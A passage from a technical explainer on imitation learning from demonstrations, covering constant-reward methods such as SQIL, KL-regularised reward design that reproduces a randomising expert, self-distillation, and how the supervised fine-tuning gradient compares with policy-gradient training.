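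Both numbers are far larger than this small problem needs. Suppose the expert lands in one of the ten states uniformly at random at every step. Then τ is 1 and the theorem requires 800,000 steps, but 100 steps include all ten states with a probability above 99.9%. Once they do, the expert earns 1 at every step, and the only policy that can do as well is the expert's own. The bound is loose because the proof requires estimating from the recording how often the expert visits each state, while the 0/1 reward depends only on whether the expert visited it at all.

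Ciosek tested the method on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker, Ant and HalfCheetah), using at most 16 episodes of demonstrations, which is thousands of steps. He compared it with behavioural cloning, SQIL (a related method with constant rewards) and two adversarial methods, GAIL and GMMIL. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the network misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. GMMIL instead measures a statistical distance between the two sets of behaviour. All the methods except cloning used the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm and 500,000 steps of interaction, and Ciosek repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

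With 16 demonstration episodes, every method except cloning worked well. With fewer, performance fell at different rates. GMMIL needed more data than the others on Hopper and Walker, while the 0/1 method reached top performance on Ant with less data than the others. The 0/1 method was competitive with the best alternative on each robot. On Hopper it took 99 minutes, close to SQIL's 95, compared with 214 for GAIL and 449 for GMMIL. Cloning took 17 seconds because it never runs the simulator, but it produced the worst policy.

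These results don't test the theorem, because the robots have continuous states and actions. Ciosek replaced the 0/1 reward with 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair, and he notes that the proof doesn't cover this version. An average 0/1 reward of 0.99 means the learner agrees with the expert on 99% of steps. With the distance-based reward, a learner that is 0.1 away from the nearest demonstration at every step also averages 0.99, without ever matching one exactly. Still, during the first 50,000 training steps on Hopper, the return from the constructed reward and the return from the simulator's own reward rose together in a nearly straight line.

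*A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre, Ciosek and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to a learner that can't act in the environment. The learner has the expert's demonstrations and a second dataset from an exploratory policy that tries every action in every state. The bound requires the same number of expert steps as Ciosek's, up to a constant factor. The main requirement is exploratory data, which grows with the eighth power of 1/η, so halving the error multiplies the amount needed by about 256. The proof reuses Ciosek's argument about streaks, so it needs the same repair.

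They tested a distance-based version on the same four kinds of robot, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. Their method scored 50 to 105 and beat the policy that supplied the exploratory data by 7 to 17 points on every robot. Cloning the expert's data scored 69 on Hopper, about the same as their method, but only 5 to 27 on the other three.

### Experts who vary their actions

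The assumption of a deterministic expert can't be dropped. Suppose a demonstrator answers a question with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. Both answers appear in the data, so both earn a reward of 1. Two optimal policies are then to always give A, which has a total variation distance of 0.3 from the demonstrator, and to always give B, which has a distance of 0.7.

Neither more data nor a better fixed reward helps. If A earns more than B, always choosing A is optimal, and if they earn the same, every mixture of the two is optimal, so the reward never singles out 70/30. This is the simplest case of the general fact behind Ciosek's restriction, that a fixed reward always has some deterministic optimal policy. In an extreme case noted by Wang and colleagues, the expert takes every possible action some of the time, so with enough data every state-action pair earns 1. They argue that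 cloning should still succeed in that case, because it uses how often each action occurs.

A developer can break ties between answers by rewarding each token separately, but the result is no better. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the data contain two answers, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". If each word is one token and each answer finishes with an end marker, the answers have 2 and 5 tokens. If every token that continues a demonstrated answer receives a reward of 1, without discounting, the total is 2 for the short answer and 5 for the long one. Maximising the total reward therefore produces the long answer every time, even if 99 out of 100 demonstrators gave the short one. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the long answer still has the higher total, 4.1 against 1.9.

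The preference comes from adding up rewards over a response that can end early. Giving each complete demonstrated answer a single reward of 1 restores the tie. So does averaging the reward per token over an endless series of prompts, because both answers then earn exactly 1 per token. This second approach is closer to Ciosek's setting. The problem doesn't arise when a prompt has only one demonstration, because the first departure from the demonstrated text loses all the remaining reward.

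The same effect appears in robot tasks. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that collected a positive reward at every step and never attempted the demonstrated task. This happened because a finished run implicitly earns 0 from then on. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), rewards that are always positive lead an agent to prolong a run, and rewards that are always negative lead it to end the run as soon as possible.

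This complicates the evidence from walking robots, where staying upright is most of the task. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) tested whether positive rewards alone were enough, and they were on Hopper but not on Walker. Good results on Hopper are therefore weak evidence that a reward conveys what the expert did.

### Soft Q imitation learning

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), short for soft Q imitation learning, proposed a similar idea in the same year as Wang and colleagues. It builds on soft Q-learning, which estimates action values Q(s, a) and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but none has zero probability. Soft Q-learning learns from a store of past experience, which SQIL first fills with the demonstrations, each with a reward of 1. SQIL then adds the learner's own experience with a reward of 0. Every training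 batch takes half its examples from each source.

The learner can learn from demonstrated states without ever reaching them, because it replays the recorded steps. It also has an incentive to return to those states when it strays, since actions that lead back to them acquire high values.

The reward in SQIL depends on who took the action. When the learner takes the expert's action in the expert's state, that step enters the store with a reward of 0. As Ciosek points out, the average reward for a pair is therefore

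ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_L),

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the shares of steps that the expert and the learner spend on it. Take a pair that accounts for 20% of the expert's steps. Its reward is 1 while the learner never visits it, 0.8 when the learner visits it on 5% of steps, and 0.5 when the learner matches the expert.

SQIL's shifting reward may give it an advantage with experts who vary their actions. The earlier demonstrator gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. If the learner always answers A, the reward for A is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, while the reward for B is 1, so the learner moves towards B. Both answers are worth 0.5 when the learner matches the 70/30 split, but it doesn't stay there because soft Q-learning gives equally valued actions equal probability. In a one-step problem with these two answers, the learner settles where the log-odds of A equal the difference in reward, which means giving A about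 54% of the time. If the demonstrator always gives A, the learner gives it only about 65% of the time.

A weaker preference for randomness would make these policies choose the highest-valued action more often, and in longer tasks later rewards can widen the gaps between action values. Still, the example shows that SQIL does not always reproduce the expert's choices, even with unlimited demonstrations.

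### SQIL as regularised cloning

Reddy and colleagues justify the constant rewards by deriving them from behavioural cloning. They write the policy in terms of Q and define V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where the sum runs over all actions. The log-probability of a demonstrated action is then Q(s, a) − V(s), which cloning maximises. This objective does not constrain Q in states that are missing from the demonstrations.

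Any Q-function implies a reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Regularised cloning penalises the square of this implied reward, weighted by λ, on both the demonstrations and the learner's own experience. The penalty favours explanations of the expert's behaviour in which most rewards are near zero, and it ties the value of each state to the values of the states that follow.

For one demonstrated step, the cloning loss and the penalty together are

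−[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + λ[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]².

Completing the square turns this into

λ[Q(s, a) − γV(s′) − 1/(2λ)]² + V(s) − γV(s′) − 1/(4λ).

The first term is the usual Q-learning error with a reward of 1/(2λ), which equals 1 if λ is 1/2, and the last term is a constant. The reward of 1 for demonstrated actions therefore comes from the cloning loss. The learner's own experience has no cloning loss, so its reward stays at 0.

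That leaves V(s) − γV(s′). If γ is 1 and the value at the end of a run is zero, these terms sum over the run to V(s₀), the value of the initial state. Regularised cloning is therefore SQIL plus a penalty on V(s₀).

The derivation shows where SQIL's rewards come from, but cloning's guarantee for unlimited data doesn't carry over to SQIL. The penalty on implied rewards pulls the solution away from the expert's policy, and leaving out V(s₀) also changes the objective. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's state occupancy, even in the limit of infinite demonstrations.

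### How well SQIL works

The clearest successes came when the learner started somewhere the expert had never been. In a car racing game with images as input, Reddy and colleagues started the car sideways, a position that appeared in no demonstration. SQIL learned to turn back onto the track and scored 375, compared with −45 for cloning and 480 for the expert. With the normal start, cloning, the simpler method, did nearly as well as SQIL, scoring 698 to SQIL's 704.

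They ran a similar test in Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, and removed parts of SQIL to see which ones mattered. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Unfamiliar start | Familiar start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Regularised cloning (with the V(s₀) penalty) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| SQIL with experience from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
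| SQIL with demonstrations only | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| GAIL | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

All the methods did well from a familiar start, but SQIL needed its own experience and had to take account of later states to do well from an unfamiliar one. Reddy and colleagues were surprised that the version with the theoretical justification did worse than the version that omits the penalty.

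SQIL also beat cloning on three Atari games, and beat a version of GAIL corrected for its bias about ending runs. The uncorrected GAIL did about as well as SQIL on Space Invaders and better on Breakout. Its rewards are always positive, which encourages staying alive, and that happens to be the goal in those games.

The Lunar Lander figures are the best 100 consecutive episodes during training, so they wouldn't reveal a later decline. Reddy and colleagues found that the falling reward did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had settled, but *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reports a catastrophic collapse in SQIL's performance on simulated robots. It attributes this to SQIL resembling a sound imitation method, except that SQIL never updates the comparison between learner and expert. As a result, the final policy has no guarantee and training needs to stop early. The related method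 that does update the comparison didn't collapse. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found occasional drops in SQIL's performance, especially with continuous actions. Without access to the true reward, a developer can't easily tell when to stop training.

Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024), in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, suggest that giving the learner's own experience zero reward does harm late in training, when much of that experience already resembles the expert's. They add a reward for this resemblance and use a second network to estimate it. On HalfCheetah with eight demonstrated runs, their method scored 4,515, compared with 1,874 for SQIL and 2,622 for behavioural cloning. With 32 runs, their method scored 4,714 and SQIL 4,637, so the change mattered mainly when demonstrations were few.

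*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a theoretical study of imitation through value functions, still lists SQIL among the empirical methods. The closest thing to a later justification is in *LS-IQ* (2023), by Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues. Their objective minimises the χ² divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the expert's behaviour and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's, and adds an entropy bonus. They show that fitting Q for this objective amounts to giving one fixed reward to the expert's steps and a lower one to the learner's.

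Their derivation requires the lower reward to be negative, as with 1 and −1, so SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 don't qualify. This difference is harmless if runs never end, because subtracting 1/2 from both rewards gives 1/2 and −1/2, which do qualify, and shifts every action value by the same amount. But SQIL also lacks a correction to the policy update that the exact solution needs.

When runs can end, the shift changes the value of an ending. Al-Hafez and colleagues handle this by treating the final state as if it kept earning a reward forever, the higher one after an expert's run and the lower one after a learner's. This is similar to the fix that stopped the agent from moving back and forth between A and B. They tested it on a small task in which an agent has to reach a green area and the run ends if it enters a red one. An earlier method that valued every ending at zero didn't reach the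 goal consistently, but it did with the corrected values.

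## Adding reward to demonstrations while penalising change from the starting model

When training maximises reward alone, no fixed reward singles out an expert who answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. RLHF also penalises departures from the reference policy. For each prompt x, its last step maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

With this penalty, the probability of a demonstrated response rises gradually as its bonus increases. Without it, the model switches to always giving that response once the bonus passes a threshold. The penalty also makes it possible to reproduce an expert who randomises, using one particular reward.

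### The optimal policy for single responses

Treat the whole response as one action, and let

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the closed form from the late-assignment example. To see why it is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log p(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x).

If we put this in place of r in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

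β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ p).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so p is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the same identity to describe models that can't represent p exactly. For these models, maximising the objective selects whichever available policy has the smallest KL(π ‖ p).

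### The bonus a demonstrated response needs

Let p₀ be the optimal probability of the demonstrated response before the developer adds a bonus. A bonus of Δ multiplies that response's weight, π_ref · exp(r/β), by exp(Δ/β) and leaves every other weight alone. Its odds against all other responses therefore rise by the same factor, and its log-odds rise by exactly Δ/β:

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Δ/β.

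In the late-assignment example, β was 1 and the bonus was 2, so the apology's log-odds rose by 2 and its probability rose from 8% to 40%.

Setting p to 1 − ε and solving for the bonus gives

Δ = β [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

Suppose the original reward treats all responses alike, so p₀ is the reference probability. With β = 0.1 and a target probability of 0.95, the first logarithm is 2.94. If the demonstrated response has a reference probability of 0.001, the second logarithm is 6.91 and the bonus must be about 0.99.

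Long responses need a much larger bonus. If a 200-token response has a log-probability of −100, the reference model gives each token a probability of about 0.61 on average, which is not especially low. The second logarithm is then 100, and the bonus must be about 10.3 to give the response a probability of 95%. Nearly all of that bonus offsets the low starting probability. A bonus of 10 gives the response 50%, and a bonus of 9.7 gives it 5%. A developer who gives every demonstration a bonus of 1 will therefore recover the first response but leave the second with practically no probability.

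The formula also shows why the effect of a given β depends on the starting model. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

As β approaches zero, the required bonus approaches the gap between the demonstrated response's reward and the best alternative's, which is the minimum bonus when training without a penalty. If an alternative's reward is mistakenly high, the required bonus is larger with or without the penalty.

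### Responses the starting model can't give

The bonus multiplies the reference probability, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability however large the bonus is. Any policy that gave it positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

Language models ordinarily give every token a positive probability, so an exact zero arises mainly when a developer cuts off unlikely tokens and uses the truncated distribution as the reference. But very small probabilities can cause similar problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines reference policies cloned from an expert, where each policy is a bell curve over continuous actions. The cloned curve never reaches zero, but it can become extremely narrow far from the demonstrated states. If the reference and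 trained policies both have a standard deviation of 0.01 and their means are 0.1 apart, the KL divergence is 50. If both standard deviations are 0.001, it is 5,000. In the experiments, the narrow reference policies made learning slow, unstable and suboptimal, and imposing a minimum width did not make it effective.

For text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations reduces the problem, because it raises the demonstrations' reference probabilities before any reward applies. If SFT raised the long response's log-probability from −100 to −20, the bonus required would fall from 10.3 to 2.3.

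### Equal bonuses keep the reference model's preferences

Suppose the demonstrations contain two answers, A and B, to one prompt. The expert gives A 20% of the time, B 79% and something else 1%. The reference model gives A 30%, B 10% and something else 60%.

If A and B both receive a bonus of 0.3 and β is 0.1, both weights grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. Their combined probability rises from 40% to 93%. But because both weights grow by the same factor, A remains three times as likely as B, at 70% against 23%. A larger bonus moves the split towards 75% and 25%, which still wrongly favours A.

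Changing β doesn't help because, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, when two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model however strong the penalty is. A and B have the same reward, so the policy mixes them in the starting model's proportions, regardless of how often the expert chose each.

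The model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy for equal rewards. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence earned 1 if its first and last tokens matched. The trained policy chose the last token based only on the middle one, so the choice couldn't depend directly on the first. As β fell, almost all its output became valid, but only because it concentrated on very few sequences. Its total variation distance from the reference model restricted to valid sequences ended at about 0.67, although another policy with the same limitation reached about 0.37.

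GX-Chen and colleagues recommend giving more reward to good responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, so that probability is spread evenly over good responses. In the example, adding β log 3, or 0.11, to B's reward would make B as likely as A. Matching the expert would require adding 0.25 instead, because the odds of B over A must rise from 1/3 to nearly 4.

### A reward that reproduces a random expert

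Applying the same correction to every response gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_E(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Putting this reward into the closed form multiplies each reference probability by π_E/π_ref, so the optimal policy is π_E. Z(x) equals 1 because the expert's probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses this link between KL-regularised training and a chosen target distribution to study how models forget.

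| Response | Reference | Expert | Reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | −0.04 |
| B | 10% | 79% | 0.21 |
| Anything else | 60% | 1% | −0.41 |

Answer A has a negative reward, even though the expert gives it a fifth of the time, because the starting model gives it more often than the expert does. The reward therefore measures the correction the starting model needs and doesn't rank answers by quality.

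Without the penalty, the optimal policy for these rewards would always answer B. The penalty adds −β log(π/π_ref) to each response's reward, so a response is worth less the more often the model gives it. When the model gives A 20% of the time and B 79%, this sum is zero for each response, and no shift of probability between them improves the objective.

Training on this reward recovers the expert only if it uses the same β as the formula. If the developer calculates rewards for β = 0.1 but trains with 0.2, the model answers A 41% of the time, B 47% and something else 13%. If the developer trains with 0.05, it answers A 2% of the time and B 98%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the result.

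The reference model must still assign some probability to every response the expert produces. A response that the reference model can produce but the expert never does would need a reward of minus infinity.

A developer also has to know π_E. If they estimate it by behavioural cloning and use the estimate in the formula, reinforcement learning on single responses can at best return the cloned policy.

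### Several steps

When responses consist of several actions, the action value takes the place of the reward, and the soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

A bonus now changes an action's log-odds by the change in its Q relative to the other actions, divided by β. For example, a demonstrated answer might have two tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.1. If β = 0.1, γ = 1, and the complete answer gets a bonus of 1 while everything else gets 0, the second token's log-odds rise by 10. The first token's rise by only 7.7, because the reference model might not go on to finish the answer. The first token's probability becomes 99.6% and the second's 99.96%. Their product, 99.6%, matches the single-response formula exactly.

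This agreement holds because adding a token leads to one known state. *From r to Q* shows that β log(π/π_ref) for each token equals its reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. Over a response, these changes add up to a constant for the prompt, so only the total reward matters. Equal total bonuses on several complete demonstrations therefore still leave their relative odds unchanged.

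The agreement fails if each token's update uses the expected reward under the old policy instead of the soft value V. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) notes that the product of such token-level targets is generally not the optimal distribution over responses. In the two-token example, the expected reward after the first token is 0.1, because the old policy finishes the answer one time in ten. One such update raises the first token's probability to 23%.

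Random transitions cause a different problem, because the policy chooses actions but can't choose their outcomes. Suppose one action leads to a bonus of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.5, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the optimal policy still picks each half the time. Applying the single-response formula to whole runs, with each run weighted by exp(return/0.1), would put the first action in 99% of them, because the weighting makes its lucky outcome more likely, which the policy can't do. Even when two demonstrated actions earn equal bonuses, the odds between them can change if they lead to different later bonuses.

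The log-ratio reward, r(s, a) = β log(π_E(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) in every state, avoids this difficulty. If every later state has a value of zero, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a), and V(s) is β times the logarithm of the sum of the expert's action probabilities, which is 1. V(s) is therefore zero too, so the assumption is consistent. The optimal policy matches the expert's in every state, whatever the transition probabilities. In the family of rewards that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* describes, this is the one whose value function is zero, so a developer can calculate it without knowing the transition probabilities.

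The result requires the expert's probabilities even in states that no demonstration reached. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* clones the expert with a policy that reverts to a fixed prior, such as uniform random actions, in unfamiliar states. The ratio is 1 in those states, so the reward is zero. If the penalty uses the same prior and the same strength as the reward, every state has a value of zero and reinforcement learning returns the clone unchanged, so it still follows the prior in unfamiliar states.

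Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, penalise departures from the clone instead of from the prior. Familiar states then have positive values, so a robot that strays gains by returning to them. But the optimal policy is no longer the clone. For example, in a one-step problem with two actions and equal strengths for reward and penalty, if the clone chooses the actions 70% and 30% of the time, the optimal policy chooses them 84% and 16% of the time.

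This is not a drawback for their purpose, because they want robots to succeed at tasks. They froze pi-0.5, a large robot-control model, and averaged its actions with those of a smaller policy trained on the log-ratio reward. The combination matched or improved on pi-0.5 across six simulated manipulation tasks and reached at least 90% success on five of them. On a real robot, it learned a task in under 30 minutes of interaction.

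### Prompts without demonstrations

The closed form gives the optimal policy for each prompt separately, so a bonus on one prompt does not change the optimal policy for another. For a prompt without a bonus, the optimal policy is still π_ref tilted by the original reward. If that reward is the same for all responses to the prompt, the model should answer it exactly as it did before training.

This applies to prompts that appear in training without a demonstration. The objective contains neither reward nor penalty for prompts outside the training set, so every policy scores the same on them.

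A neural network doesn't learn each prompt separately, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Training it to apologise for a late assignment may lead it to apologise for a missed meeting, or may damage an unrelated skill. The exact result doesn't predict either of these kinds of generalisation.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show in a simple model how such side effects can depend on the training objective. Their learner is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Maximum likelihood training on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, even when both curves are already correct. Minimising the KL divergence from the learner to a target that includes both behaviours keeps the old behaviour, and disturbs it by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the distance between the curves grows. The guarantee doesn't cover old behaviour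 that the developer leaves out of the target.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Developers seldom know an expert's probabilities for whole responses. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) takes a substitute from the model itself. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt x and a demonstration c, while the student sees only the prompt. The student generates responses and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on them.

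They derive this from the log-ratio reward by assuming that the teacher approximates the optimal policy. The reward for a response is then log π(y|x, c) − log π_k(y|x), where π_k is the current student. They drop β, arguing that rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. That is true only without a penalty. With one, rescaling the reward changes the optimum, as the A and B example showed. This error doesn't affect the training method, because it matches the teacher directly, which corresponds to β = 1.

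The target is how the model responds after seeing a demonstration, which can differ from what the demonstrator did. Shenfeld and colleagues worded the prompt so that the teacher would answer in its own way instead of copying the demonstration. On a benchmark of software tool calls, the base model solved 42% of the problems and the teacher solved 100%. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. When they trained one model on three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while under SFT performance on each task fell once training on the next began.

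Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found a cost. They derive the optimal policy when a developer averages the distillation loss over many demonstrations and adds a KL penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(E_c[log(π₀(y|x, c)/π₀(y|x))]/(1 + β)).

Here π₀ is the base model, and E_c is the average over demonstrations c. The effective reward is the average amount by which conditioning on a demonstration raises a response's log-probability. Two correct answers can have different effective rewards, because the teacher assigns higher probability to answers that resemble the demonstration it is given.

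Suppose 80% of the demonstrations are A and 20% are B, and the teacher has a 99% probability of repeating whichever demonstration it is given. With β = 0, the optimal student answers A 94% of the time. If the student's own answers become the next demonstrations and the teacher behaves as before, A's share rises to 98%. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards for A and B would keep the starting ratio.

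Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects with two language models, using the student's own correct answers as demonstrations. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single response, and pass@16 is the share of questions for which at least one of 16 responses is correct. The table shows averages across the four subjects and three runs.

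| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

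Self-distillation was more accurate than GRPO on a single try but gained much less from further tries. The largest difference was for Olmo on biology, where pass@16 was 56.4 for self-distillation with one demonstration and 80.9 for GRPO. In materials science, however, Olmo did better with self-distillation on both measures. Token-level entropy, which measures the variety in individual token choices, was a poor guide to the gain from further tries. It was higher for self-distillation than for GRPO on these questions, even though self-distillation's repeated answers solved fewer additional problems.

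A second task made the loss easier to measure. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph in which several correct routes passed through different categories, such as birds or fruit. Training used 16,000 graphs, some with short routes to the target and some with long ones. Self-distillation did well on graphs like those in training, but it used the fewest categories and failed completely on a test that blocked some routes. GRPO with an added reward for diversity used many more categories.

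The researchers then replaced the student's own answers with correct paths from other models and varied how diverse those paths were. The students still used few categories, however diverse the demonstrations. This is direct evidence that diverse demonstrations don't ensure diverse imitation. The formula only partly explains this result, because it assumes a fixed teacher. In these experiments the teacher was a moving average of the student, so it could inherit the student's narrowing preferences.

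## Whether training finds the policy that imitates

With β = 0.1, a bonus of about 10.3 makes the optimal policy produce a 200-token demonstration 95% of the time, even if the demonstration's log-probability under the reference policy is −100. But training starts from the reference policy and takes small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For this demonstration, the gradient is so close to zero that the model would stay where it started.

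### The gradient for an exact match

Suppose a response earns 1 if it matches the demonstration y* exactly and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of the demonstration, p = π(y*|x). Because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

∇p = p ∇log p.

A policy gradient method estimates the gradient by sampling responses from the model and averaging the reward times ∇log π(y|x). Only samples that match the demonstration contribute. When log p is −100, the demonstration's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have included the demonstration, so every gradient estimate would have been zero.

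Computing the gradient exactly wouldn't help much either. Suppose a model has a single parameter u, the log-odds of the demonstration, and training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. If p is the probability of the demonstration, maximising the reward raises u at the rate p(1 − p), while maximising log p raises it at the rate 1 − p. The table gives the training time each method needs to bring p to 50%, in the same units.

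| Starting probability | Maximising the reward | Maximising log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

When p is small, the time to maximise the reward grows roughly as 1/p, while the time to maximise log-probability grows only as log(1/p).

The bonus of 10.3 multiplies the reward gradient by 10.3, which makes no practical difference. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, because it is minimized at the reference policy, so its gradient there is zero. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which for an exact match is √(p(1 − p)). This changes the factor p in the gradient to roughly √p, which is e⁻⁵⁰ here, but only if at least one sampled response earns the reward.

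### How supervised fine-tuning removes the factor

SFT maximises log p, so its gradient is ∇p/p. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write this as a policy gradient:

∇log π(y*|x) = E_{y∼π}[ (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where 1[y = y*] is the exact-match reward. The model samples the demonstration with probability p, and the weight 1/p cancels that probability. In practice SFT doesn't sample at all, because the dataset supplies the response.

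*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares the two gradients on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The task suits the comparison because a label is short enough to sample and its probability is easy to compute. Tajwar and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier either to maximise the log-probability of the correct label or with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, using a reward of 1 for the correct label. Maximum likelihood training improved the classifier steadily, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image.

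They also propose a compromise, MaxRL, which averages ∇log π over the successful samples instead of over all of them. With N samples, its expected gradient is

∇p · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p.

If N is much larger than 1/p, this gradient is close to the SFT gradient. On ImageNet, MaxRL with enough samples closely tracked maximum likelihood. If N is much smaller than 1/p, the gradient is only about N∇p. For the demonstration with a log-probability of −100, a thousand samples would give a gradient a thousand times larger than a single sample would, which is still far too small.

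### What the identity leaves out

The identity equates two gradients at the model's current parameters, with the weight 1/p held fixed. It doesn't make SFT and exact-match reinforcement learning the same objective. (The link between SFT and inverse Q-learning is a separate result.)

For one demonstration, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. With several prompts, dividing by p gives more weight to those on which success is rare, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the best policy can change. Suppose a model with limited capacity can either give each of two demonstrations a probability of 0.5, or give one of them 1 and the other 0.01. Reinforcement learning favours the second option, which almost never reproduces one of the demonstrations, because its average reward is 0.505 rather than 0.5. SFT favours the first, because its average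 log-probability is −0.69 rather than −2.30.

The same difference appears with the demonstrator who gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that gives A with probability q matches a randomly drawn demonstration with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This probability is highest when q = 1, whereas maximum likelihood gives q = 0.7.

Tajwar and colleagues express the gap between the objectives as a series:

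log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising expected reward keeps only the first term, and the later terms matter most when p is small.

Another limit is that developers usually apply the identity to one token at a time. The expectation is then over the model's own next token, but the text before that token still comes from the demonstration. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that rewriting the gradient this way doesn't train the model on contexts it generated itself. The model therefore gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes, which is the weakness of behavioural cloning.

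Researchers also disagree about whether the weight 1/p makes SFT unstable. Wu and colleagues argue that it produces excessively large gradients when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, which Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, call gradient explosion. Li, He and colleagues reply, correctly, that the sampling probability cancels the weight. A language model turns a score for each token, called a logit, into probabilities, and the gradient with which SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. An algorithm that sampled from the model and multiplied by 1/p would have wildly varying updates, but SFT doesn't sample from the model. SFT does push hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, and this may be harmful if those tokens are noise.

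### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant. Since p∇log p = ∇p, this restores the factor that SFT removes, but for single tokens instead of whole responses. For a demonstrated token with a probability of 0.8, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.16 under DFT and 0.2 under SFT. At a probability of 0.01, the magnitudes are 0.0099 and 0.99.

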